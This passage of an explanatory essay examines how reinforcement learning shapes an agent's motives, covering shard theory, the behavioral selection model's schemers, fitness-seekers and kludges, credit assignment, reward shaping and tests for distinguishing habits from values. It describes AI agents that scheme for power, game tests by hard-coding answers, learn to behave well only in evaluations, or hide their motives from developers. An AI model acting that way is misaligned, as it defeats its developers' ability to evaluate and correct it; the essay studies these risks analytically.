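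- *Kludges* are mixtures of more specific motives that add up to high-scoring behavior. The coding agent might want to pass valid tests, to pass faulty tests when it notices them, and to write in a style that the reward model likes.

The agent that Pope and Turner describe would be a kludge of motives, each of which needs to correlate with reward only in its own narrow range of situations. Many motives could meet this condition, including habits and simple rules, such as never touching the test files, that do not aim at any further result.

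Agents from all three classes could behave identically in training and very differently afterward. A schemer would look for chances to gain power. A fitness-seeker would probably keep doing whatever seemed likely to be reinforced. A kludge might behave much as it did in training, or some of its motives might cause strange behavior in a situation that training never covered.

Mallen and Shlegeris add "implicit priors" to choose between motives that lead to the same behavior. These priors include everything else that makes some motives more likely than others, such as pretraining and any tendency of networks to learn simple or fast computations. They also doubt that real training finds the best possible behavior. An AI that gets caught cheating a few times early on may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward. They concede that their model will not help much in predicting the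 result if each update depends heavily on the motives already there.

### Varied tasks

Turner accepted, in the exchange with Christiano, that thinking about reward might help on every task. Other broad motives might too, which is a reason to expect that training on many tasks will produce them. An agent trained in one building can get full reward by always heading for the red door, but that rule will fail somewhere if the agent is trained in a hundred buildings.

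Broad motives may also get more reinforcement than narrow ones. In the small policy from the trash-robot example, each success adds $\eta\, G\,(1-p)$ to the weight of every active feature. Suppose there are twenty kinds of task, with one narrow feature for each and one general feature that is active in all of them. If all the weights start at zero and the tasks are equally frequent and equally rewarded, the general feature's weight grows twenty times as fast as each narrow feature's. It soon makes up about 95% of the weight favoring the right action in every task.

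That result depends on two assumptions. First, the general feature has to favor the right action in all twenty tasks. A motive like "do whatever the grader will reward" can do this only if the agent can work out what the grader will reward. Second, the general feature has to be active from the beginning. If the narrow rules come first and already make the right action 99% likely, the factor $1-p$ is only 0.01, and a success strengthens the general feature a fiftieth as much as it would at even odds.

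When an AI has no narrow motive suited to a new task but knows what would score well, Mallen and Shlegeris expect reinforcement to shift influence toward motives such as fitness-seeking and scheming. They compare this with the way language models learn general patterns of text instead of memorizing each document. In reply, one reader pointed to studies in which larger models memorized a greater share of their training documents. A large network may have room for both general patterns and special cases.

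Turner's diamond story describes a broad motive unrelated to graders. In the story, designers want an AI that will make a lot of diamonds. They first train a network to predict data and imitate people. Then they reward it for approaching a diamond and penalize it for approaching substitutes, including a sapphire, a group of five chairs and a shiny white object that isn't a diamond. Later tasks range from real-world mazes to simulated chess, and the AI gets to be near a diamond after completing each one. Because a diamond is present at every reward, Turner expects the diamond-shard to become stronger than any other and to activate in most situations.

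The designers in the story make diamonds the common element. In ordinary training, the common element might be completing the task, following the instructions or pleasing the grader. As long as all three go along with reward, the argument from varied tasks gives no reason to expect one over the others.

The number of tasks may also matter less than the number of ways of scoring them. A developer could train a model on thousands of problems but score them all with the same reward model and a set of tests. Mallen and Shlegeris think it quite plausible that a handful of motives, perhaps one for each kind of reward function, would then be enough to get the highest reward. These motives would be much broader than a taste for juice pouches, but the agent would still have several.

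Developers also test a model before releasing it, often on measures they kept out of its training. These tests can expose narrow motives that happened to match the training reward, and give developers a reason to train again. Mallen and Shlegeris warn that if developers try to remove those motives by training on something too close to the tests, they may give the model a new context-dependent motive to behave well in evaluations.

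### Speed

Narrow rules have the advantage of speed. A robot that grabs trash on sight can act sooner than one that first works out how grabbing trash would affect its reward. Some developers penalize long answers, which directly favors quick methods. Even without a penalty, the number of layers in a network limits how many sequential steps of computation it can perform in a single pass.

Narrow rules have less of a speed advantage for an agent that can remember its conclusions. Someone who cares only about the general welfare can work out the benefits of keeping promises once and remember the result. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, makes this point in *Value systematization* (2023) and adds that narrow values can be slow when they conflict or do not clearly apply. For example, religious scholars can argue for years over how an old rule applies to modern life. Speed is therefore a stronger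 reason to expect an agent to use narrow rules than to expect it to have no broader values behind them.

### Motives that crowd out others

Shards may differ in how strategically they steer the agent. Suppose a person has a shard for health and another for candy, and the health-shard favors walking home by a street without a candy store. The candy-shard then has fewer chances to activate and be strengthened by reward. Over time, the more strategic shard might control most decisions. Pope and Turner expect something like this to happen.

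Avoiding a context does not by itself weaken the shard it triggers. In the small policy above, an inactive feature keeps its weight. The candy-shard would not grow stronger while the person stayed away from the store, but it could be as strong as ever when a friend suggested going in. Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all the weights a little at each update, could weaken a shard, and so could later learning that reused the same parts of the network.

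This kind of erosion can also remove broad motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), a follow-up to the behavioral selection model, agrees that a single goal that applies in every context might have an advantage, because reinforcement would strengthen it in more situations. But a schemer also needs reasoning about when to stop pursuing reward. If no occasion to stop comes up in training, that reasoning may erode, leaving a fitness-seeker.

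Ngo gives a related example in which a broad value becomes narrower. An AI that wants to acquire resources goes through further training in environments where money is the only resource. Wanting money would earn just as much reward there as wanting resources in general, and if the narrower value is simpler for the network to represent, the broader one may disappear. Ngo calls this *value concretization* and suggests that it happens in people too, as when someone who cared about having friends in general comes to care mainly about a few particular ones.

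### Values that merge on reflection

An agent that can examine its own motives might decide to reorganize them. Ngo calls one way of doing this *value systematization*, in which an agent learns to represent its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader value. The clearest human example is utilitarianism. Someone begins with ordinary moral feelings about honesty, fairness and kindness, and comes to see them all as ways of promoting welfare.

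Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and what he calls conservatism, the wish to keep the values one already has. Utilitarians put more weight on simplicity than most people do, and accept conclusions that others find repugnant. Simplifying one's values can also reverse an old value in practice. For example, a person who once valued honesty for its own sake may decide that it matters only for its effects, and begin to lie when lying is useful. Ngo thinks discussions of shards tend to miss this possibility. Negotiation among shards could leave some with almost no power.

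Thane Ruthenis, commenting on the essay, asked why a mind would want to make such a change. An agent that cares about Alice and Bob may find it convenient to promote the health of the whole economy, since that is easier to track at a large scale and tends to help them both. But the economy is then only a means, and the agent has no reason to stop caring about Alice and Bob. Ruthenis suspects that people make the switch because they have pursued the broad goal for so long that they forget its purpose.

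Ngo replied that narrow values are often not well defined. Someone who values honesty has to decide whether a misleading silence counts as lying, and what to do when honesty conflicts with kindness. A broader value can settle such questions, which the original values often leave unanswered.

This explains why a reflective agent would need to develop its values further, but merging them is only one way to do that. Another commenter suggested that a person could add an exception whenever two rules clashed. Skilled people often seem to learn this way. For example, a chess player's sense of what to do can gain detail and exceptions with practice. An agent that reflected this way would end up with more contexts than it began with.

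The human evidence is also limited. Ngo observes that people seem especially inclined to systematize their moral views but rarely feel the need to systematize their tastes in food. He expects early human-level AIs to be more conservative about their values than people are, since artificial networks have more capacity and more data than brains and can more easily maintain complicated values. How far reflection merges an agent's values may depend on how much the agent already cares about simplicity.

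### The diamond agent reflects

By the time the AI in Turner's diamond story is clever enough to examine its own values, it has shards for diamonds, power and games, and weaker ones for reward and human approval. The diamond-shard has several subshards. One favors acquiring diamonds and is active in most situations, while another favors looking at them and is active mainly when some are nearby.

Because the subshards activate in different contexts, an AI with diamonds in front of it may stop to look at them and miss a brief chance to acquire a hundred more elsewhere. Collecting the distant diamonds first and then returning to look at the nearby ones would have served both subshards better. Turner expects the AI to notice such losses and rewrite itself to avoid them. He calls this a "values handshake" among the shards, and it leaves the AI with one utility function that is active in every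 context.

In his critique *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubted, among other things, that the interest in diamonds would survive this process intact. Turner answered that the AI's existing values would guide its choice of new ones, so an agent that decides mainly by how many diamonds will result would reject a utility function if adopting it would not lead to diamonds.

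Turner's reply is persuasive for an agent that understands the likely effects of the change, though Turner agreed that the process could go wrong. The reply also assumes that the diamond-shard is strong at the time of the handshake. A weak shard has less influence, and Turner describes the handshake as an agreement among the shards that are active at the time. If no game is present, the shard for games may have no influence on the agreement. Even an agent that protects its strongest values might therefore lose most of its narrow ones, including some that had completely controlled its behavior in their contexts.

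## How reinforcement reaches the steps before the reward

In Turner's diamond story, the designers only ever reward the AI for getting near diamonds, but it acquires a shard for power, which was useful for reaching them. A *subgoal* is a state or event that an agent brings about on the way to something else, such as holding the key in Door Key. Reinforcement can reach a subgoal in three ways. The return from a whole episode can credit every action in it, a learned value estimate can pass predicted reward back to earlier steps, or a designer can reward the step directly.

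To keep the arithmetic short, treat Door Key as three decisions: fetching the key, opening the door and walking to the goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, with no deduction for time, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that always takes the right step then has these returns, which are also its value estimates once it has learned the task:

| Situation | Right next step | Return from here |
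|---|---|---|
| At the start | Fetch the key | 0.81 |
| Holding the key | Open the door | 0.9 |
| Door open | Walk to the goal | 1 |

### Credit from the whole episode

After a success, REINFORCE makes all three actions more probable. The formula given earlier multiplies each return by an extra $\gamma^{k-1}$, which here cancels the differences in the table, so each step gets a multiplier of 0.81. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) describes the popular variant that drops this factor. In that variant, fetching the key gets 0.81 and the final step gets 1. In both versions, fetching the key gets at least 81% as much credit as the final step, although nothing in the algorithm represents what a key is for.

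Over many episodes, the credit for fetching the key also depends on how often the agent goes on to finish. If an agent holding the key finishes in one attempt out of ten, fetching the key has an average return of 0.081. Once the agent finishes every time, the average rises to 0.81. The agent therefore tends to learn the last step first, and each step it masters raises the credit for the one before.

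In Pope and Turner's story of the baby and the juice, learning follows the same order. The baby first learns to grab a pouch that is in front of it. One day it happens to turn around, sees a pouch, and grabs it as it has already learned to do. The reward strengthens the turn as well as the grab. Later, when the baby has a model of its surroundings, reward strengthens the thinking that led it to plan a route to juice it could not see.

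Udell gives a similar example with a lollipop. A baby cries at random, which brings the lollipop close enough to trigger an existing tendency to reach for bright red disks. The sugar then reinforces both the crying and the reaching. Udell guesses that the brain might assign credit by a rule as crude as strengthening everything that was active in the last 30 seconds but inactive immediately before that.

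An adult may realize years later that an old decision was a mistake and act differently from then on, without any new punishment. Udell admits that shard theory has no good account of how credit assignment improves over a lifetime. *Shard theory is it true for humans* also criticizes the theory for leaving out top-down influences that may make learning in the brain less local. If a person's understanding affects which steps get credit, the timing of rewards alone will not predict what that person comes to value.

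### Credit from a prediction

Crediting only what happened in the last 30 seconds would miss a key picked up a minute before the reward. Value estimates can cover longer gaps because they let one step take its credit from the next. *Temporal-difference learning* does this with an error computed after each step:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

$V(s)$ is the value estimate for the state the agent left, $V(s')$ is the estimate for the state it reached, and $r$ is any reward it received on the way. The algorithm adds a fraction of $\delta$ to $V(s)$. In an actor-critic method, it also makes the action more probable if $\delta$ is positive and less probable if $\delta$ is negative.

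Suppose all the estimates start at zero and each update removes the whole error. In successive successful episodes, the errors are as follows:

| Success | Fetching the key | Opening the door | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Third | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third episode, the agent gets credit for fetching the key as soon as it picks the key up, before any reward arrives, because a forecast of reward strengthens the action. The credit would be the same if the agent then got lost and ran out of time, because the lost reward would produce negative errors at the later steps. Under plain REINFORCE, the same failed episode would give fetching the key no credit, and with a baseline it would weaken that action.

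Real algorithms remove only part of the error at each update, so credit moves back more gradually than in the table. *Eligibility traces*, which are short-term records of recent states, speed this up by letting one error update all of those states at once. If the trace is multiplied by 0.72 at each step, the first success raises the estimate at the start by 0.52. Subramanian and colleagues report that researchers have found signals like these in several animals and brain regions.

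By the fourth success, every error is zero, so the tendency to fetch the key stops growing. Subramanian and colleagues trace temporal-difference learning back to the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, in which an animal learns only when something surprises it. REINFORCE with a baseline works the same way. It reinforces the key step by $0.81 - V$, where $V$ is the value estimate at the start. That amount is 0.81 when the agent expects nothing, 0.41 when it expects 0.4, and zero when it expects the full return of 0.81.

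The agent can predict the full return only if it behaves reliably. If it fetches the key with probability $p$ and earns nothing otherwise, an accurate estimate of the return at the start is $0.81p$. When it does fetch the key, the remaining reinforcement is $0.81(1-p)$, which is about 0.4 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.008 when $p$ is 0.99.

When net reinforcement reaches zero, the weights that produce the behavior stay the same. The agent keeps fetching the key as reliably as before until something else changes those weights. An established tendency therefore persists without further net reinforcement.

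### When the key becomes useless

Without the door, the agent can walk straight to the goal for a return of 1, or fetch the key first and get 0.9. The detour still succeeds every time, and its return is lower only because it takes longer.

Suppose the policy is a *softmax*, which gives each action a score $\theta$ and sets the probabilities in proportion to $e^{\theta}$. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the exact gradient for such a policy. Apart from a factor for how often the agent visits the state, it is the action's probability times its *advantage*, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's average. If $p$ is the probability of fetching the key, the average return is $0.9p + (1-p)$, and the gradient on the key's score is

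$$p\,\big(0.9 - [\,0.9p + (1-p)\,]\big) = p(1-p)(0.9-1)$$

This is $-0.025$ at $p = 0.5$ and about $-0.001$ at $p = 0.99$. The agent with the settled habit therefore unlearns it about 25 times more slowly at first, even though the detour reduces both agents' reward by the same amount.

This is because an agent that almost always fetches the key has few episodes without the detour to compare against. At $p = 0.99$ its average return is 0.901, so a trip by way of the key returns only 0.001 less than average. About 99% of the gradient comes from the one episode in a hundred in which the agent walks straight to the goal and does noticeably better than average. A batch of 64 episodes has a slightly better than even chance of containing no such episode, in which case it teaches the agent almost nothing about the detour.

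With exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, the habit takes about 540 updates to fall from 99% to 50%, and about 475 of those are spent getting from 99% to 90%. An agent that starts at 99.9% needs roughly 5,000. Learning would also be slower with a discount factor of 0.99, because the detour would lower the discounted return by 0.01 instead of 0.1, making each gradient a tenth as large.

A third option can make matters worse. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, describe an example with three actions that pay 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The first two could be the direct walk and the detour, and the third could be aimless wandering. The policy starts with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. Both good actions pay far more than the average return of about 0.15, but the policy tries the 0.9 action more often, so that action's score initially rises more than four times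 as fast as the best action's. The policy settles on the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), where the example first appeared, reports that with the two small probabilities swapped, the policy was close to the best one after 100 updates. In this example, a difference of a few percentage points at the start determines which good action becomes established.

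Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, studied policies that had settled on an action before the environment changed and made another action better. When a policy is nearly certain of its action, both the average update and its random variation shrink towards zero, so neither the learning signal nor sampling noise helps the agent break the habit. Their alternative gradient estimator keeps some of the noise, so the action scores drift until the agent starts trying other actions again.

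Slow unlearning therefore comes partly from the algorithm. Many developers add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random so that it still sometimes tries the direct walk, though the bonus can change which policy is best. Mei and Osband instead give more weight to actions that are both rare and better than average. They prove that this removes the trap when each state has its own scores, but give a counterexample in which states share weights, as in a neural network. In their tests on an image-classification task, a network still recovered faster with their method than with the ordinary one.

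Shared weights also affect when the agent fetches the key. Suppose half the training rooms have a locked door and half have no door, and no feature of the network yet distinguishes them. Fetching the key gains 0.81 in the locked rooms and loses 0.1 in the others, compared with heading straight for the goal. The average update therefore makes the agent more likely to fetch the key in both. The detour can start to fade in the rooms without a door only when something in the network responds to the door's absence, which lets the key-fetching tendency become tied to a narrower context.

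All of this assumes that training continues. If a developer freezes the weights before removing the door, the agent will keep making the detour, like Gwern's simple network with the left lever. The frozen case matters most for a system that has left training, although a system that keeps learning after release would fall between the two cases.

### Paying for the key

A designer can add a reward of 0.5 for picking up the key instead of waiting for the agent to find the whole sequence by chance. This strengthens the step from the first time the agent takes it, even if the agent never reaches the goal. But it can change which behavior earns the most. Suppose the agent can drop the key and pick it up again. Doing this forever earns $0.5 + 0.81 \times 0.5 + \dots$, or about 2.63, while finishing the task earns only 1.31. In this example, any bonus above 0.19 makes repeating the pickup more rewarding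 than finishing.

The designer could give the bonus only once per episode. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly but can still change which path is best for the agent. In the room without a door, a single bonus of 0.5 makes the detour worth 1.4, compared with 1 for the direct walk, so further training would strengthen the detour rather than gradually eliminate it.

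Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this sort to the form of the bonus. Klassen (2016) quotes one of them in slides of the same title. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist in training for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, and the cyclist rode in circles of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point.

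*Potential-based reward shaping* avoids the problem. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds to every move from $s$ to $s'$ the reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the potential is 0.5 whenever the agent holds the key, and 0 otherwise. Picking up the key then gives a reward of $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, and dropping it gives $-0.5$. Discounted by one step, the penalty is $-0.45$, so picking up the key and dropping it again adds no net reward. Finishing the task ends the episode, where the potential is 0, so the agent loses the reward it received for the key.

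| Plan | Goal reward only | With a plain bonus of 0.5 | With a potential of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door: key, door, goal | 0.81 | 1.31 | 0.81 |
| Locked door: pick up and drop the key forever | 0 | 2.63 | 0 |
| No door: key, then goal | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| No door: straight to the goal | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The general proof adds up the extra rewards along any path of $T$ steps. Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything cancels except the two ends:

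$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which is the same whatever the agent does. Otherwise, an agent that ran out of time while holding the key would keep the shaping reward for picking it up. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that single moves around a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward, and that only the discounted total has to cancel.

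Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing further about the environment, no other bonus that depends only on the agent's moves is sure to leave the best policies unchanged, except one that rescales the original rewards.

The potential can track progress through a series of subgoals. In one of Ng and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent has to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rises with each flag. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, asked ten people to name subgoals for two navigation tasks and a robot-arm task, and raised the potential each time the agent reached one. The agents learned faster than with ordinary reinforcement learning or with randomly chosen subgoals. A potential that was high only at each subgoal worked poorly, as the agent would have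 lost the added reward as soon as it moved on.

If the designer sets $\Phi$ to the value estimates $V$, the shaped reward for a move is $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which is the temporal-difference error. A critic that passes credit back to the key therefore has much the same effect as a designer who rewards fetching it through a well-chosen potential. With perfect estimates, the shaped reward would be 0 for fetching the key and −0.081 for standing still at the start, so the agent could choose well by looking only one step ahead.

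### Best policies and learned motives

According to the theorem, a designer can reward subgoals without changing which policies are best, as long as the rewards have the right form. Such rewards are safe in that sense, but the theorem is little help in predicting what motives an agent acquires as it learns.

The theorem does not predict how fast an agent learns. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount, for instance by drawing exploration away from the useful parts of the environment. Two training runs with the same best policy could therefore have made very different amounts of progress when the developer stops them, and one agent might still have a habit that the other had lost.

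The effect also depends on the algorithm. Gupta and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves the average policy gradient unchanged when the algorithm credits actions with full returns, although it can make individual updates noisier. In the example, an agent that picks up the key but never reaches the goal gets 0.45 and later loses all of it, so on average the shaping doesn't strengthen its tendency to fetch the key, whereas a plain bonus would have. But early in training, an actor-critic agent that updates after every step reacts to the 0.45 before losing it.

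Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) showed that, for Q-learning with a table of estimates, shaping leads to the same updates as starting the learner with higher estimates for states with higher potential. Rewarding the agent for getting the key is then the same as having it start out expecting keys to lead to reward. Bahrpeyma cautions against extending this result to neural networks without qualification.

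A starting expectation can have lasting effects when several policies are equally good. Suppose a red key and a blue key are the same distance from the start, either one opens the door, and holding the red one has a potential of 0.5. The theorem still holds, since both keys lead to a return of 0.81. But a Q-learning agent that usually picks the action with the highest estimate will probably try the red key first and keep using it. Shaping doesn't change which policies are best, but it influences which of them the agent learns. If the agent later finds a red key and a blue key in a room with no door, the theorem doesn't predict what it will do, because the agent never trained in that room.

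Picking up the key is strengthened even without a direct reward, because the reward at the goal already gives it a credit of 0.81. The form of the reward does affect how to interpret an agent that collects useless keys. If the agent trained with a plain bonus of 0.5, collecting keys was part of the highest-scoring behavior, so a reward optimizer would have collected them too. If it trained with a potential, or with the goal reward alone, the detour to the key lowered its return in every room without a door. Fetching the key in those rooms must be left over from rooms where it was useful, whether as a value or only as a habit.

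## When a subgoal counts as a value

Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, held that a person's motive can persist after the need it first served is gone, and called this *functional autonomy*. For example, a man who first went to sea to earn a living still longs for the sea years later, when he is a wealthy banker and no longer needs the wages. A miser who learned thrift in poverty goes on hoarding when rich, and a student who takes a course only because it is required may become absorbed in the subject for life.

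The personality psychologist Gordon Allport argued against theories that explained all adult motives by a few inborn ones. William McDougall, for instance, traced both the philanthropist's kindness and the collector's enthusiasm to the parental instinct. Allport accepted that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but thought they eventually stop depending on them, as a grown tree no longer lives off its seed.

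Like Allport, shard theory holds that learning creates new motives, but it also offers a mechanism, which Allport mostly lacked. Persistence is weaker evidence of a motive in a trained network than in a person, because frozen weights preserve useless habits too. Showing that an agent wants the key therefore takes more evidence than persistence.

### Objections to functional autonomy

Behaviorists could explain a lasting interest by cues that persist. In an example that Allport takes from Edwin Holt, an angler who has always fished in fine June weather feels like fishing whenever the weather in the city turns fine. Allport replied that this explanation makes interests depend on chance. It doesn't explain why a motive, once aroused, overcomes obstacles, or why people look for occasions to act on it. Shard theory falls somewhere between the two views. A shard needs a trigger, as the angler's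 urge does, but a mature shard then works through a planner that can deal with obstacles.

McDougall raised a harder problem. If a means can turn into a motive, then habits and skills should gain driving force as people perfect them. Yet adults walk, speak and get dressed almost entirely for the sake of something else. Allport conceded the point and restricted the principle to skills that are still incomplete. A toddler walks for the sake of walking, and a new driver wants to master driving, but an experienced driver just wants to get somewhere. Interests in science or a craft last because the work is never finished.

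This restriction explains walking, but it makes the principle harder to refute, since a defender can always say that a persisting interest was not yet complete. Reinforcement learning suggests a different answer to part of McDougall's objection. Updates driven by prediction error shrink to zero once the agent succeeds reliably, so further practice need not keep strengthening the motive. This does not explain why people come to love the sea but not buttoning a shirt.

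The old motive might also serve a new purpose. The banker may want to sail because it relieves the strain of banking, in which case sailing is still a means to an end. Some later learning theorists explained the desire for money similarly, saying that people become anxious without money and that getting it relieves the anxiety. Examples from ordinary life can't rule out such explanations, because nobody has removed the suspected new purpose to see whether the motive persists.

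Allport's evidence includes rats that kept taking a long path to food after they had learned a short one, and rats that still cleaned their ears unusually often a month after an experimenter first put an irritant on their ears. Neither result shows that a rat *wanted* the long path or the cleaning. Allport later separated these self-maintaining routines from interests and values, and conceded that there was no simple test of how far a given motive had become independent.

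### Four reasons to fetch a key

A formula can keep the possibilities apart. It is only an illustration, and Pope and Turner do not use it. Suppose an agent in Door Key gives each plan $a$ a score, and tends to choose the plan with the highest:

$$\text{score}(a) = w_G\,P(\text{goal}\mid a) + w_K\,P(\text{key}\mid a) + w_R\,R(a) + h(a,\text{cue})$$

- $P(\text{goal}\mid a)$ and $P(\text{key}\mid a)$ are the chances, according to the agent's own predictions, that the plan leads to the goal and to holding the key.
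- $R(a)$ is the reward that the agent believes the plan will earn.
- $h(a,\text{cue})$ is the pull of a trained response to whatever the agent currently perceives.
- $w_G$, $w_K$ and $w_R$ are the weights the agent gives to the goal, the key and reward.

An agent pursues the key *instrumentally* if it fetches the key because it expects the key to lead to something else it wants. If only $w_G$ is positive, the key matters only to the extent that it raises the chance of reaching the goal. A *habit* is the term $h$, which does not depend on what the action will lead to. An agent pursues the key *for its own sake* if $w_K$ is positive, because it then favors plans that end with the key in hand even when it expects nothing further from them. A reward-seeker has a positive $w_R$.

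Pursuit for its own sake comes in degrees. With $w_G = 1$, $w_K = 0.2$ and the other terms at zero, the agent would give up as much as 20 percentage points of its chance of reaching the goal to hold the key. An agent can also have all four motives at once. Someone may go to work for the salary, out of routine, because they enjoy the work and because the boss is watching.

### Five tests

These motives produce the same behavior in ordinary Door Key, where the agent needs the key and earns reward for completing the full sequence. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change something, make sure the agent knows about the change, and observe its behavior before any new training can alter it.

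For the tests, imagine that the green square is a charging pad and that the agent can sense its own battery.

The experimenter could first fill the battery, so that the agent has no reason to recharge. Psychologists have used this kind of test, called a *devaluation test*, on rats and people. An agent that fetched the key only to recharge should now leave it alone. One that still fetches the key may want it or may be acting from habit, and this test can't distinguish the two. The result is also harder to interpret if the agent was always low on power in training, because filling the battery then removes an internal cue as well as the reason to recharge. A habit or value that only a low battery triggers would disappear too, and the key would look like only a means to recharging.

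If the experimenter removes the door, the pad is as attractive as before, but the agent no longer needs the key to reach it. A planner that understands nothing is locked walks straight to the pad. An agent that has a habit of getting the key, or that values it, still detours to get it. A planner that mistakenly believes it will need the key later also makes the detour, so the experimenter has to check what the agent expects.

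Blocking the usual route is better at exposing habits. The experimenter might put the key in a closed box that the agent can open but has never had to open to get a key. An agent that wants the key, for any reason, will open the box, while one acting from habit will bump against it or give up. The obstacle has to be really new, because an agent following a simple rule like "step toward any key in view" can get around a wall that has moved, which looks rather like planning.

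Blocking the route to the key and removing the door together is more informative than doing either alone. An agent that wanted the key only to open the door would have no use for it, and an agent acting only from habit couldn't get it out of the box. If the agent knows that there is no door and that keys earn no reward, but opens the box anyway, it probably values the key.

An experimenter can identify a reward-seeker by changing the agent's beliefs about reward. A reward-seeker will leave the key on the floor if it is convinced that doing so now earns the reward. The original Door Key agent has no such beliefs, but language models do, and researchers have run a version of this experiment on them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a related method, the "honest test", in which developers credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful or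 unproductive. An AI that wants reward should accept, even knowing that the developers will then try to train the tendency away. An AI that wants to keep its influence after training should decline to hide its motives, so a refusal doesn't prove that its motives are good.

Beliefs can also be mistaken for values. Suppose a coding model loses reward by refusing to hard-code the answer to a faulty test. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that training might make the model want to hard-code answers, or might only make it believe that the developers want this. The developers can tell which happened by convincing the model that they don't want hard-coded answers and seeing whether it stops.

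The last test places the agent outside its training contexts, for example in a meadow with a key but no doors or pads. A planner ignores the key unless it can see a use for it. An agent acting from habit picks it up only if the meadow contains the right cue. An agent that values the key picks it up if that value is active in the meadow. An agent that leaves the key might still value keys indoors, so the test measures how broadly the value applies, and a negative result does not rule the value out.

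A reward-seeker is harder to predict when there is no obvious reward. Mallen and Shlegeris think it would probably act on the possibility that it is still in training.

| Change | Planner with one goal | Creature of habit | Agent that values the key | Reward-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The end loses its worth | Leaves the key | Fetches it if the cue remains | Fetches it if the value is active | Fetches it only if it expects this to earn reward |
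| The key stops leading to the end | Leaves the key | Fetches it | Fetches it | Fetches it only if it expects this to earn reward |
| The usual route to the key is blocked | Finds another route if it needs the key | Repeats old movements or gives up | Finds another route (stated) | Finds another route if it expects the key to earn reward |
| Beliefs about what is rewarded change | No change | No change | No change (stated) | Switches to what it now expects to earn reward (stated) |
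| The agent leaves its training contexts | Fetches the key only where it is useful | Responds only to a familiar cue | Fetches it only where the context triggers the value (stated) | Probably acts as though a grader might be present |

The entries marked "stated" apply claims that Pope and Turner make about other examples. In those examples, a baby plans a route to juice it can't see, and Turner's robot keeps collecting trash after it learns what the reward button does. They also claim that shards in general depend on context. The reward-seeker's switch follows from Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, at least for an agent that wants reward above all. Apart from Mallen and Shlegeris's guess about reward-seekers outside training, the other entries are inferences from the definitions.

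The predictions in the first two rows, which are the closest to functional autonomy, are therefore inferences even for the agent that values the key. To predict what a particular agent will do with a full battery, shard theory would need a criterion for when a means becomes an end.

### A separate shard or part of an older one

In Pope and Turner's account, grabbing a juice pouch is a subshard of the juice-shard. Fetching the key could likewise be a subshard of a shard for the charging pad, or it could be a shard of its own. When the battery is full and the pad loses its worth, key-fetching should fade if it depends on the pad-shard being active, but continue if it has its own trigger.

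The bidding formula from earlier can be used to estimate the size of the effect. Let fetching the key have a strength of 2 and leaving it a strength of 0, and suppose that a full battery lowers the pad-shard's activation from 1 to 0.1. The agent then fetches the key about 55% of the time if the key-fetching tendency is part of the pad-shard, and about 88% of the time if the tendency is a separate, fully active shard. During training, when the battery was always low, the agent would have fetched the key about 88% of the time in either case and earned the same reward.

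The definition of a shard does not settle whether a subgoal counts as a value. A shard consists of computations built by similar past rewards, and the Door Key agent received only one kind of reward. On a strict reading, everything it learned belongs to a single shard, and a leftover interest in keys is a piece of that shard that remains after the rest has gone. But Turner's diamond agent also received all its rewards near diamonds, and Turner gives it one shard for diamonds and another for power. He treats looking at diamonds as only a subshard, and does not explain in the story why power gets its own shard.

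One possible criterion is how many ends a subgoal has served. Money pays for food, company and shelter, so many different rewards strengthen the tendency to earn it, and that tendency doesn't belong to any one older shard. Power would also meet this criterion, since it helped the diamond agent in many kinds of tasks. But having many uses makes it harder to test whether a subgoal has become a value. Someone who keeps earning after losing interest in food may still want money for shelter, so an experimenter would have to remove every remaining use before concluding that the person wants money for itself.

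The order of learning suggests another criterion. Reinforcement usually reaches the last step first, so the agent may already be thinking about the pad when it learns to fetch the key. Success then strengthens two tendencies that were active together, a tendency to fetch the key because it leads to the pad and an attraction to the key itself. While the door stays locked, both produce the same actions. The attraction to the key takes less computation, so pressure for speed might favor it, and the agent might eventually fetch the key without thinking about the pad. This is less likely if the agent has computation to spare or often enters rooms where the key is useless.

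Both criteria are guesses about how to complete the theory. Allport left much the same gap. He wrote that the tie to the original motive breaks as a person matures, but he didn't say what breaks it.

### When reward is the means

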